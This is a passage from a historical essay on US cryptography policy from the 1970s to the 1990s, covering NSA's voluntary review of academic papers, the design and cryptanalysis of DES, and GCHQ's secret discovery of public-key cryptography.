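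Foley took her figure from a congressional hearing on 29 March 1982, so it is probably an earlier count. Landau's figure of 35 is harder to explain, because her article cites work from as late as September 1982, but she may have used a count that was already a few months old. The right starting date for a count is also unclear. The National Research Council later dated the procedure to 1980, the group voted in January 1981, and NSA's director did not write to the American Mathematical Society to explain how it would work until April 1982. Some authors were sending NSA their papers anyway. MIT told the National Science Foundation that it routinely sent NSA all its cryptography research when it sent the work to other experts for comment.

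American cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, or at most about 170 between the vote and the autumn of 1982. By Wallerstein's figure, NSA saw more than a quarter of them. It asked for changes to about one in 23 of those it saw.

Only general descriptions are available for later years. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that the procedure was still in effect and that NSA had made only a few requests for changes over the whole period.

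### The paper that NSA was afraid of

Inman praised the scheme to Congress in 1982, although it was much weaker than what he had asked for. According to Wallerstein, Inman's agency was less satisfied. It disliked the precedent, presumably because asking for more later would be hard. It also worried that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, might slip through the review and do serious damage.

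The damage from publication could be serious because cipher equipment stays in use for decades. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and NSA was designing equipment it expected to use until 2030. It often modified old designs gradually instead of replacing them, so a paper that revealed how to attack the newest version could also shorten the life of older ones.

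Simultaneous submission to NSA and a journal made a breakthrough paper harder to stop. By the time NSA read a manuscript, the journal's referees had it too, and the author might already have sent copies to friends, as Diffie and Hellman had done with "New Directions in Cryptography". NSA could ask an author to remove a section, but it couldn't retrieve every copy, so it wanted to see papers before journals did. The academics had good reason to refuse, since an author might lose credit for a discovery if publication was delayed.

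NSA expected the danger to grow as businesses took an interest and more researchers entered the field. If it was right, the first 46 papers were poor evidence of how well the review worked. They showed that NSA objected to very little ordinary research and that authors would make small changes when asked, but they didn't test whether an author would suppress the best result of his career at NSA's request.

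Wallerstein was careful not to recommend the arrangement to other sciences, because cryptography was unusual in three ways. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The reviewing agency used cryptography and had people who could understand the papers. Very few papers would have interfered with the agency's work. In other fields, officials would have found it far harder to judge the harm a single paper could do.

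### Conditions on grants

Review was less voluntary for researchers who needed government money. The National Science Foundation approved Adleman's disputed grant on 9 December 1980, but on new terms. He had to notify the foundation immediately of any result that might require classification, let it review the material before he published, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. If the work was classified, he had to help the government collect all his notes.

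When Rivest's turn came, MIT objected that these terms conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and were unnecessary because NSA already received all the results. The two sides negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The following April President Reagan signed an executive order that required grant holders to protect any result they believed needed classification. This left the first judgement to the researchers, so a mathematician without a clearance was supposed to recognise what NSA would want to keep secret.

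NSA also began to pay for unclassified research at universities, as Atkinson had suggested in 1978. It made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year, and Landau counted four grants, including support for work on factoring. The National Science Foundation kept funding cryptography too, after a decision at White House level that both agencies would do so. The foundation reserved the right to fund a project whatever NSA thought of it, so Pierce overstated NSA's influence in claiming that it had gained control of the foundation's spending on cryptography. The number of cryptography proposals the foundation received rose by ten percent, as it did in other areas of theoretical computer science.

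### From cryptography to science in general

The government treated researchers in other fields much more harshly. In August 1982 the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense threatened to enforce the arms export rules against an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, and the organisers withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers. Under voluntary review, by comparison, cryptographers had made only minor changes to two papers.

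That year the National Academy of Sciences published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the report of a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Wallerstein's study of the cryptographers is an appendix to the report. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would inhibit scientific work and eventually weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security. The panel recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

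The panel did not think that all university research should be free of restrictions. It allowed for some where a technology met four conditions together:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term;
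- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Cryptography arguably met the first two conditions. The last was harder to meet because good cryptographers were already publishing in other countries. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had returned to Israel, for example.

Reagan made part of the panel's thinking official on 21 September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike industrial development and research that companies keep to themselves. Fundamental research was to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controls on federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government had to classify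 the work. Officials could not create an intermediate category for papers that were unclassified but too sensitive to publish.

The directive exempted restrictions under existing statutes, so the export and invention secrecy laws still applied. It also didn't affect the voluntary review, because a request that an author can refuse isn't a restriction. And it didn't protect companies doing research with their own money. The two best-known disputes of the next few years both arose in areas the directive didn't cover.

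### The Army and the zero-knowledge proof

In July 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, applied for an American patent on a method for proving one's identity. The method improves on passwords because it lets a person prove that he knows a secret number without revealing anything about it. A simplified version uses the modulus 77 from the earlier examples. The prover keeps the number 10 secret and publishes 23, the remainder when 10² = 100 is divided by 77.

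1. He picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The checker tosses a coin. On heads she asks for the random number, and on tails she asks for the random number times the secret.
3. On heads he sends 5, and she checks that 5² = 25. On tails he sends 50. She checks that 50² = 2,500 leaves the same remainder as 25 × 23 = 575, which it does, because both leave 36.

An impostor can prepare for heads or tails but not both, because anyone who could answer both questions could divide 50 by 5 and get the secret. So an impostor has an even chance of passing one round and less than one chance in a million of passing twenty. The checker learns nothing that would help her impersonate the prover, because each answer is either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number that he never uses again. For a large modulus, finding the secret from the published number is as hard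 as factoring.

On 6 January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. The inventors had to warn every American who knew about the work that disclosing it could mean prison, and to report every foreigner they had told. The inventors were foreigners who had done the work abroad and had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. According to Schneier's textbook, the government rescinded the order within two days, after word spread among academics and the press. Shamir and others suspected that NSA had arranged the reversal, but the agency did not comment.

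If they were right, NSA had changed a good deal since its order against Davida, because this time it had helped undo the Army's mistake.

### Merkle's cipher paper

By the late 1980s Ralph Merkle was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He designed ciphers to run quickly as software on ordinary computers and described them in "A Software Encryption Function". Xerox sent the paper to the NSA before publication. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox complied.

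But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer in California. In July 1989 Gilmore posted it to a discussion group on Usenet, which carried messages between computers in many countries. NSA's objection had no practical effect after that, and Merkle presented the ciphers at a cryptography conference the following year.

The leak happened the way NSA had feared in 1982. While the agency was dealing with the author and his employer, a reviewer who had promised the agency nothing had a copy. The paper introduced no new mathematical principle, but NSA wanted to stop it. The author's side had cooperated fully, but one unwilling person with a network connection was still able to publish it.

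### Peace or failure

Pierce wrote in 1984 that the scheme "has failed". He quoted the journalist James Bamford, who said that the researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, and he reported that NSA was threatening to enforce restrictive laws instead. Their verdicts are hard to reconcile with the 46 papers. Bamford's book came out in 1982, the year NSA set out its procedures, so he may have judged too early.

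Pierce had a better argument from the history of voluntary censorship. In the First World War the American press agreed to withhold military information, but publications outside the agreement printed it. A 1954 Commerce Department scheme to keep businessmen from sending unclassified data abroad did little better. Voluntary censorship did work in the Second World War, when the government issued a short code naming the kinds of information to withhold. The cryptographers worked in peacetime and had no such list, and someone outside their agreement made Merkle's paper public, much as outside publications had printed military information in the First World War.

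The National Research Council took a more favorable view in 1996, finding no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. Its source was a 1994 report to the computing society ACM by a panel that included Landau and Diffie. Their involvement gives the finding some weight, since neither was inclined to excuse NSA, and Landau had written a decade earlier that it was too soon to tell. But a count of NSA's requests can't include researchers who avoided the subject. Pierce mentions one who turned down a National Science Foundation grant because he feared that NSA would control his work.

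Foley thinks that NSA did better by cooperating with academics than by trying to censor them, and that seems right for the 1980s. The public fights over papers mostly stopped, NSA learned early what many researchers were doing, and the researchers kept the right to publish. The arrangement put little burden on either side because NSA objected to so little. It was never much use for keeping an important result secret, as the agency had said in 1982.

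## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 1994

While NSA and the academics argued over papers, they also argued over a cipher that the government wanted everyone to use. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set rules for the computers that federal agencies bought, had decided the government needed a single good cipher for its unclassified data. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), NBS asked the public for designs in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a design, which NBS judged the best after consulting NSA and adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

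IBM had a cipher ready because a banking customer had wanted to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, as Coppersmith (1994) recalls in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. A thief who tapped the line could pick out the message that authorised a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. Don Coppersmith worked on the design, as did Horst Feistel, who had previously worked for the Air Force and Mitre.

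NBS published DES in full, so anyone could build it, but neither IBM nor NSA would explain some of the choices in it.

### How DES works

DES enciphers 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. Its basic operation is adding binary digits without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the same number twice therefore cancels out. DES splits the 64 bits into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round it

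1. copies the right half and repeats some of its bits, which stretches 32 bits to 48;
2. adds 48 of the 56 key bits, with a different selection in each round;
3. cuts the result into eight groups of six bits and looks each group up in its own table, called an S-box, which gives four bits;
4. shuffles the resulting 32 bits, adds them to the left half, and swaps the halves.

The receiver decrypts by running the same steps with the key selections in reverse order. Adding the same 32 bits to the left half again undoes each round, so the S-boxes don't have to be reversible.

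The S-boxes are the most important part of DES because every other step only copies, shuffles or adds bits. A cipher made of those steps alone would reduce to linear equations that anyone could solve for the key. NBS printed the 512 numbers in the eight S-boxes but not IBM's reasons for choosing them.

### Fifty-six bits

IBM originally planned a 64-bit key. NSA tried to persuade the company to use 48 bits, according to the declassified NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so searching all the 56-bit keys was 256 times faster than it would have been with 64 bits and 256 times slower than with 48.

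Diffie and Hellman worked out what such a search would cost. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, summarise their estimate: a chip could try one key every microsecond, and a machine with a million of these chips would cost about $20 million. It would try every DES key in about a day, at about $5,000 for each key it found. The same machine gives an idea of what the two sides were bargaining over:

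| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

NBS held a workshop on the question in August 1976. Its officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines, but this did not address the concern about special-purpose machines. Most participants thought that such a machine would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and then need six months to ten years to try all the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Hellman later proposed a cheaper method, in which the attacker spends 2.3 years preparing tables and can then find 100 keys a day on a $4 million machine. The attacker normally has to get a message of his own choosing enciphered under each key, though in some circumstances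 a message he knows but did not choose is enough.

The Senate's intelligence committee looked into DES in the same investigation that covered Joseph Meyer's letter. In its April 1978 summary, it reported that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. It said IBM had made all the decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. The committee couldn't settle the argument about search times, but the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years. It also noted that NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which suggests the agency didn't think criminals could break it.

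In a 1979 speech, Inman called it "totally false" that NSA had intervened in the development of DES and tampered with it "so as to weaken it cryptographically". Corrigan-Gibbs calls this denial misleading, if not incorrect, and that seems fair. A shorter key makes the cipher easier to break, even if, as Inman could have argued, it leaves the cipher's inner design untouched. The Senate committee had already told the public that NSA influenced the key length. The declassified history added that NSA had asked for a shorter key than it got.

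Inman later explained that NSA wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from everyone except a country with "a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". On that account, Inman, Diffie and Hellman may have agreed about more than they realised. Most criminals and competitors could not afford a $20 million machine, but a large intelligence agency could. They disagreed about whether this was a defect, as Diffie and Hellman thought, or a reasonable balance, as NSA did.

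### The unexplained tables

Outsiders could calculate the cost of a key search, but they had no comparable way to check the S-boxes. In 1976 a group including Hellman, Diffie and Merkle studied the tables and, as Coppersmith acknowledges, worked out several of the design rules. Somebody had evidently chosen the numbers with care, but the patterns might have been meant either to block an attack that outsiders didn't know about or to give NSA a secret way in.

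NBS held a second workshop in September 1977. The participants concluded that DES was sound, but some objected that they couldn't assess it fully because IBM wouldn't share all its design criteria. IBM replied that NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. So outsiders knew the agency was hiding something about the design, and many speculated that it was a trapdoor.

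### Following a difference through a table

In 1988, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir at the Weizmann Institute began developing differential cryptanalysis, the attack that eventually explained the design of the S-boxes. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a particular way, gets the machine to encipher both, and studies how the difference changes as they pass through the cipher.

This helps because adding the same key to two blocks doesn't change the difference between them. For example, 0101 and 1110 differ by 1011, because they differ in every position except the second. Adding the key 0110 to both gives 0011 and 1000, which still differ by 1011. The attacker can therefore follow the difference as far as an S-box without knowing the key.

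Heys, in *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, uses a small S-box with four bits in and four bits out, taken from the first row of the first DES table. It replaces each input with the output beside it:

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1110 | 1000 | 0011 |
| 0001 | 0100 | 1001 | 1010 |
| 0010 | 1101 | 1010 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0001 | 1011 | 1100 |
| 0100 | 0010 | 1100 | 0101 |
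| 0101 | 1111 | 1101 | 1001 |
| 0110 | 1011 | 1110 | 0000 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 1111 | 0111 |

Eight pairs of inputs have any given difference. For four of the fifteen possible input differences, the outputs of those eight pairs differ as follows:

| Input difference | Output differences (number of pairs) |
|---|---|
| 0001 | 1010 (2), 1100 (2), 0011 (1), 0111 (1), 1001 (1), 1101 (1) |
| 0100 | 0110 (3), 1011 (2), 0011 (1), 1001 (1), 1100 (1) |
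| 1011 | 0010 (4), 0101 (1), 0111 (1), 1101 (1), 1111 (1) |
| 1111 | 0100 (3), 1001 (2), 0001 (1), 1011 (1), 1110 (1) |

The row for 1011 is the most uneven of all fifteen. Half of its pairs produce the output difference 0010, and an attacker can use this to find a key. Suppose a toy cipher adds a first key to a four-bit message, looks up the result in the table, adds a second key, looks up the result in the same table again, and adds a third key. To find the third key, the attacker does the following:

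1. He has the machine encipher all eight pairs of messages that differ by 1011. After the first look-up, four of the pairs differ by 0010, whatever the first key is, and the second key doesn't change this.
2. He guesses the third key, removes it from both results of each pair, and uses the table backwards to undo the second look-up.
3. He counts how many pairs now differ by 0010.

If the three keys are 0110, 0100 and 1001, the messages 0101 and 1110 encrypt to 0110 and 0001. Suppose the attacker guesses 1001 for the third key. Removing it gives 1111 and 1000, which the table takes back to 0101 and 0111, and these differ by 0010. A guess of 0000 gives 1010 and 0011, which differ by 1001. Over all eight pairs, the correct guess scores 4, three wrong guesses score 2, four score 1 and the other eight score 0. The attacker has therefore found the third key without knowing the first two.

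### Breaking DES, barely

In DES the attacker has to predict the difference between two messages through many rounds, and his chance of success shrinks as the rounds add up. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds. In one round, the halves that go into the S-boxes are identical for both messages, so the prediction always holds. In the next, three neighbouring S-boxes receive different inputs, and each must still give the same output for both messages. The chances of this are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, or about 1 in 234 combined. To break the full cipher, the attacker has to get through six such rounds, which has a chance of about 1 in 234⁶, or 1 in 2⁴⁷.

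Biham and Shamir presented their first results at a conference in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes, and any version with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. Against the full 16 rounds, the attack took 2⁵⁸ steps, more than the 2⁵⁶ needed to try every key. They later refined it to need only 2⁴⁷ chosen messages.

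Their attack barely beat trying every key, but DES might have resisted it by luck, so they tested what happened when they changed its tables, the S-boxes. When they replaced all eight with random ones, they needed only about a million pairs of messages in 97 percent of cases. An attack of the same basic type on the real tables needed 2⁵⁷ pairs, more than 100 billion times as many. Changing one of the 512 numbers in the real tables could reduce that to 2³⁷.

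After seeing the attack, other researchers tried to strengthen DES by proposing S-boxes in which every output difference was equally common, so that no row would stand out as 1011 does in the small table. Biham and Shamir showed that this change would make DES far weaker, because about 2³⁰ pairs would then be enough to break it. Two inputs to a single S-box could give the same output even if they differed only in bits that no neighbouring S-box receives, so the attacker would have to be lucky with only one S-box at a time instead of three.

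Designers who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis produced weak ciphers. FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, could be broken with about 128 chosen messages. Breaking a 16-round version of Khafre, one of the ciphers in the paper that NSA had asked Xerox not to publish, took about 1,500 encryptions and an hour on a personal computer.

### What IBM had known

Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to defeat it. People at IBM called it the "T attack". Coppersmith published the design rules in 1994. One requires that inputs differing in a single bit give outputs differing in at least two bits. Another allows at most 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference, whereas in the small table half of the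 pairs can.

The most telling rule limits the chance that two different inputs to three neighbouring S-boxes produce the same output. IBM had recognised this as the attacker's best opportunity and arranged the tables to reduce the chance to 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, the same figure that Biham and Shamir found years later.

Coppersmith writes that IBM and NSA discussed whether to publish the rules, and that "it was decided" not to, because they would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers and reduced the American lead over other countries. The case of FEAL suggests that they were right about the attack's power. Walter Tuchman, another IBM developer, described NSA's part more bluntly. In a passage from Steven Levy's book quoted in the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, he said that the agency asked IBM to stamp its documents confidential, and that the team numbered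 them and locked them in safes: "They said do it. So I did it." In effect, this part of IBM's work on a public standard had moved into the closed community.

Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes, so he had a personal interest in defending them. But anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and Biham and Shamir had already shown that the tables resist the attack unusually well. These facts don't rule out another secret in the tables. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack his team had known, he refused to answer.

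It is also unclear how much credit NSA deserves. The same encyclopedia article quotes Schneier as saying it took academics two decades to realise that the agency's "tweaks" had improved DES. Coppersmith credits IBM's team with the design, and the Senate committee's phrase "indirectly assisted" could fit either account.

### An attack that IBM had not prepared for

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui presented a different attack, called linear cryptanalysis, which uses sums of bits that agree more or less often than they would by chance. In the small table, for example, the sum of the last two input bits equals the sum of the first and last output bits for only 2 of the 16 inputs, instead of the 8 expected by chance. An attacker who assumes that the sums differ will therefore be right seven times out of eight.

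He links such bets from round to round to get a statement about bits of the message and bits near the end of the cipher. The statement is true slightly more or less than half the time, depending on the sum of certain key bits. With enough messages, he can tell which, and so learn that sum.

IBM had a rule that no single output bit should be too close to a sum of input bits. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had no stronger rule that also covered sums of several output bits. In the small table, a single output bit agrees with a sum of input bits at most 12 times in 16, while some sums of output bits agree with a sum of input bits 14 times. Coppersmith thought the weaker rule gave DES some protection, and he recommended the stronger one for future ciphers. IBM's team had apparently not known of Matsui's attack, though this doesn't show whether NSA did.

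The attacks on the full cipher need very different things:

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Trying every key | A little known text and up to 2⁵⁶ trials on his own machines |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 2⁴⁷ messages of his choosing, or about 2⁵⁵ that he merely knows |
| Linear cryptanalysis | 2⁴⁷ known messages, later reduced to 2⁴³ |

*Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) describes an attack that needs 2⁴⁷ messages, and Matsui later used the method to recover a DES key in an experiment. His attack is easier to mount than Biham and Shamir's because the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages, but they must all be enciphered with the key under attack. A machine that enciphered a million eight-byte messages a second would need almost four and a half years for 2⁴⁷ of them. Coppersmith objected to comparing 2⁴⁷ messages directly with 2⁵⁶ possible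 keys, since an attacker can buy more machines to try keys but can't make the victim encipher more messages. He thought neither attack was a practical threat.

Researchers came to agree with him about the S-boxes and with Diffie and Hellman about the key. About 25 years after IBM designed DES, *A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES* still described trying every key as the most realistic attack, and attributed the cipher's end mainly to its short key.

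The closed community had strengthened DES's tables but pressed for a weaker key. It could not explain the tables without revealing the attack they were meant to stop, and it would not admit what it had wanted for the key. To outsiders, both looked like NSA interfering in private and refusing to say why. Inman's denial made this worse because he used the same words to reject a suspicion about the tables that was apparently unfounded and a complaint about the key that was largely correct. Anyone who could see that he was misleading them about the key had little reason to believe him about the tables.

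## What the two communities learned of each other, and who had been ahead

In 1982 Whitfield Diffie went to Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, to ask James Ellis whether the agency had invented public-key cryptography before Diffie did. Campbell's April 1999 newspaper article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* traces Diffie's suspicion to the early 1980s, when he heard that NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had claimed in a speech that NSA discovered public-key methods "in the early seventies" and classified them. Somebody had evidently given Diffie British names as well, because he knew about Ellis and Clifford Cocks, whose work was still secret.

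### An evening in Cheltenham

Bomgardner quotes a classified memo from that September in which Ellis described the meeting. Ellis had put Diffie off several times. Before agreeing to meet him, he consulted GCHQ and NSA, and heard that Diffie "was causing trouble", was looking for snippets of information and had no clearance.

Diffie had offered dinner but insisted on a pub, which annoyed Ellis ("a salesman doing this would get sacked"). Ellis assumed the drink was meant to get him to talk. They had a snack and three pints of strong cider each, and Diffie ended up befuddled. Ellis walked him around the town and gave him black tea at home until he was fit to drive.

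At first Diffie asked indirect questions, which Ellis deflected, once by denying that he was a cryptographer. Then Diffie suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis answered, "That is what you did. Who said I did?" Diffie remarked that Ellis and Cocks must be peeved that he and Hellman had got all the credit. Ellis said he couldn't discuss such matters.

Ellis believed he had learned something and given away practically nothing. He kept the technical details to himself, but his refusal to discuss the subject can't have done much to change Diffie's mind, since a man with no connection to it would have had no reason to refuse. Ellis found Diffie charming and advised colleagues to be "neither fearful nor complacent" about people like him. He thought it was better to avoid such meetings, but that anyone who couldn't should find out as much as possible beforehand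 and remember that visitors "have no magic powers to get information unless we give it".

Diffie remembered the conversation differently. He told Wayner (1997), in *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery*, that within an hour of their meeting Ellis had said, "You did much more with this than we did." If so, Ellis admitted what he was supposed to hide, and he had good reason to leave that out of a memo his superiors would read. But Diffie was recalling the conversation years later, and if it took place on the evening described in the memo, he had drunk a lot of cider. By 1982 GCHQ had some reports in a safe, while the academics had digital signatures and a growing literature, so the remark was fair whichever account is right.

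Diffie wasn't the only outsider who had heard something. Cocks told Chalkdust that rumours about GCHQ's work circulated for years, and that many academics he had worked with asked him about it, which was "a bit awkward really". The academics learned no mathematics from the rumours, since they already had the methods.

GCHQ's staff were free to read what outsiders published, but they could also be slow to hear of it. Ellis commented on Diffie and Hellman's conference paper within weeks, but Cocks only found out by chance, while reading *Scientific American* one lunchtime, that three people at MIT had rediscovered his scheme. CIOL dates this to 1976 and gives the article's title as "New Directions in Cryptography". But that paper appeared in an engineering journal, and the magazine's column on RSA came out in August 1977, so the version in Chalkdust is more likely.

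### Ten more years of secrecy

GCHQ nearly made its work public in 1987. According to Singh, disclosure could no longer hurt it by then, and a famous invention would impress the customers it was seeking beyond the armed forces and diplomats. Ellis, who retired that year, wrote his history of the work. He promised to mention no specific applications and only techniques that were already public, which suggests that he expected outsiders to read it.

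Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, which embarrassed the government enough to make GCHQ cautious. Ellis's own rule was that secrets can come out once keeping them brings no further benefit. By that rule the work was ready for release in 1987, but the unrelated scandal over Wright's book kept it secret for another ten years.

People have given several reasons for the release. Cocks was due to present a new idea about public-key cryptography at a conference in Cirencester on 18 December 1997, and he says GCHQ expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early versions. A GCHQ spokesman told Wayner that the release was part of the new Labour government's "pan-governmental drive for openness". Campbell describes it as partly a tribute to Ellis, who died on 25 November. Singh dates the decision to that summer, so the tribute can't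 have been the original reason, but the other two explanations are compatible.

Ellis's history went up on the web on 16 December, three weeks after his death. (Schneier gives the date as 1 December, but Campbell gives the 16th, and Gutmann (1997), in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, alerted a cryptography mailing list that day.) More papers followed, bringing the total to six by the spring of 1999.

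Malcolm Williamson told Wayner that he had felt bad when others found the same solution, but that this was one of the restrictions of working for the government. Hellman sympathised, but pointed out that the British had agreed to work in secret. He also thought the British had had an advantage, because he, Diffie and Merkle were "working in a vacuum", without thirty years of classified literature to draw on. The head of the company that held the RSA patent said the news wouldn't affect its business. Patents reward inventors for telling the public how an invention works, which GCHQ hadn't done.

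### Were the papers genuine?

The agency had published retyped text without images of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" in Campbell's article. The papers did not show where they had first appeared or who had received them. CESG said it had only converted them for the web, but it would not provide copies of the originals, so historians couldn't rule out that someone had changed the wording or the dates.

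A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, later collected the reasons for doubt. One was a suggestion by Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, that officials might have altered the papers to attribute them to CESG instead of GCHQ. That would matter to a historian of the agencies, but it wouldn't change who worked out the mathematics first.

The contributor also noticed that Williamson's 1974 description of Cocks's method does not match Cocks's note as released. Williamson wrote that the method transmits two bits for every bit of message, but in the note the enciphered message is about as long as the original, so the ratio should be closer to one. Perhaps Williamson had seen a fuller version. The contributor's simpler explanation is that Williamson counted N, the number the receiver has to send first. If N has a hundred digits and is used for a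 single hundred-digit message, two hundred digits are transmitted. The ratio approaches one only if the receiver uses the same N for many messages.

In March 2016 GCHQ released scans of Ellis's two reports from 1970. *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (Baker, 2016) lists them as CESG research reports 3006 and 3007. Baker also found a scan of Cocks's note, apparently made from a printout of an earlier scan. He compared the scans with the retyped versions and found only layout differences and a few copying errors, such as "MI" for the table M1. The report on analogue encryption, which was new to the public, contained a scheme for telephone wires that Ellis admitted was insecure. An eavesdropper can defeat it by measuring both the voltage and the current.

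The scans largely settle the matter for Ellis and Cocks. They didn't include Williamson's papers, but Andrew Arenth described Williamson's work in his NSA memorandum 21 years before GCHQ made any public claim.

### Did NSA have it in the 1960s?

If Inman was right, NSA may have been ahead of both GCHQ and the open researchers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, collected the evidence on a Columbia University web page, *nsam 160*. He reports Inman as claiming that NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, which would mean the mid-1960s. Campbell's version of the claim, "in the early seventies", is easier to explain because GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its allies. Campbell suggests that Inman may not have been fully briefed on where the idea came from.

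The case that NSA invented public-key cryptography in the 1960s depends mainly on a conference session that Diffie organised in 1993 to honour Gustavus Simmons, who was retiring from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons said he had first read about public-key cryptography in *Scientific American*, on his way to give a talk in Australia. He saw at once how useful it could be for controlling nuclear weapons, his field, so he tore up his talk and wrote a new one on the plane. The next speaker, Jim Frazer, had recently retired from a senior post at NSA. He said that NSA had invented public-key cryptography because of a memorandum that President Kennedy signed on 6 June 1962, and Simmons nodded vigorously.

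The memorandum, National Security Action Memorandum 160, concerns locks to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons in NATO. Matt Blaze, a colleague of Bellovin's, obtained it from the Kennedy Library, together with a censored supporting memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In a sentence that survives between the two largest deletions, Wiesner predicts that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". Bellovin thinks the important word is "deter". People are less likely to misuse a weapon if others can prove afterwards who gave the order, and a digital signature provides that proof. In a lecture reported in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013), he called this the probable "seed" of an NSA invention.

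This relies heavily on one word. A lock also deters people, because they can't use the weapon without the combination. Bellovin concedes that ordinary cryptography is enough for arming a weapon, and the first such locks were mechanical, with five digits. When he first discussed the memo with Wayner in 1997, he said he saw nothing in it that would require public-key cryptography, though he thought it might have led people to ask the right questions. Bellovin (2004) notes that Frazer's account disagrees with the British claim, which is better documented. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, a transcription of the papers, presents them as evidence that NSA was first, but they show at most that somebody had a need.

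Bellovin's other argument concerns the STU-III, an NSA secure telephone that used public keys. He had heard that the project began in the mid-1970s, and he doubts that NSA would have trusted top-secret calls to new mathematics without years of study. But the earliest starting date he could find in print was 1983. Even if the earlier date is right, NSA could have got the idea from GCHQ.

No public document shows that NSA had the idea of public-key cryptography before Ellis, though there is some reason to think that people there worked on it early. The historian David Kahn asked the agency in the 1990s to declassify documents about it, and a staff member told him that "the guys who did this" didn't want to be interviewed yet. But NSA's own papers suggest that the British were first. Arenth credited Williamson when assessing the damage to his own agency, and it would have been odd for him to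 leave out an NSA invention from the 1960s. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a page honouring the three in 2021, credits them with discovering public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. And if NSA did invent it to control nuclear weapons, it's strange that Simmons, who worked on that problem, had to learn about it from a magazine.

### How long the secrets lasted

For each secret finding, the table gives the time until outsiders independently published the same thing (the rediscovery lag) and the time until the secret work itself became public (the disclosure lag).

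| Finding | Secret date | Independent publication | Rediscovery lag | Disclosure | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis's idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | about 6½ years | December 1997 | 28 years |
| Cocks's scheme | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3½ years | December 1997 | 24 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | autumn 1974 | November 1976 | about 2 years | December 1997 | 23 years |
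| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years | 1994 | 20 years |

Some of these dates could reasonably be different. Ellis had his idea in 1969, a little before he wrote it up. Merkle devised his first method less than five years after Ellis's report, but it was not published until 1978. The date for differential cryptanalysis is IBM's, and NSA may have known of the technique earlier. December 1997 is when Ellis's history made the three British findings public, and some of the original reports came out later.

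The closed community was ahead in every row of the table, but its lead in public-key cryptography was shrinking. GCHQ made its three discoveries over almost five years, while outside researchers published theirs within ten months of one another.

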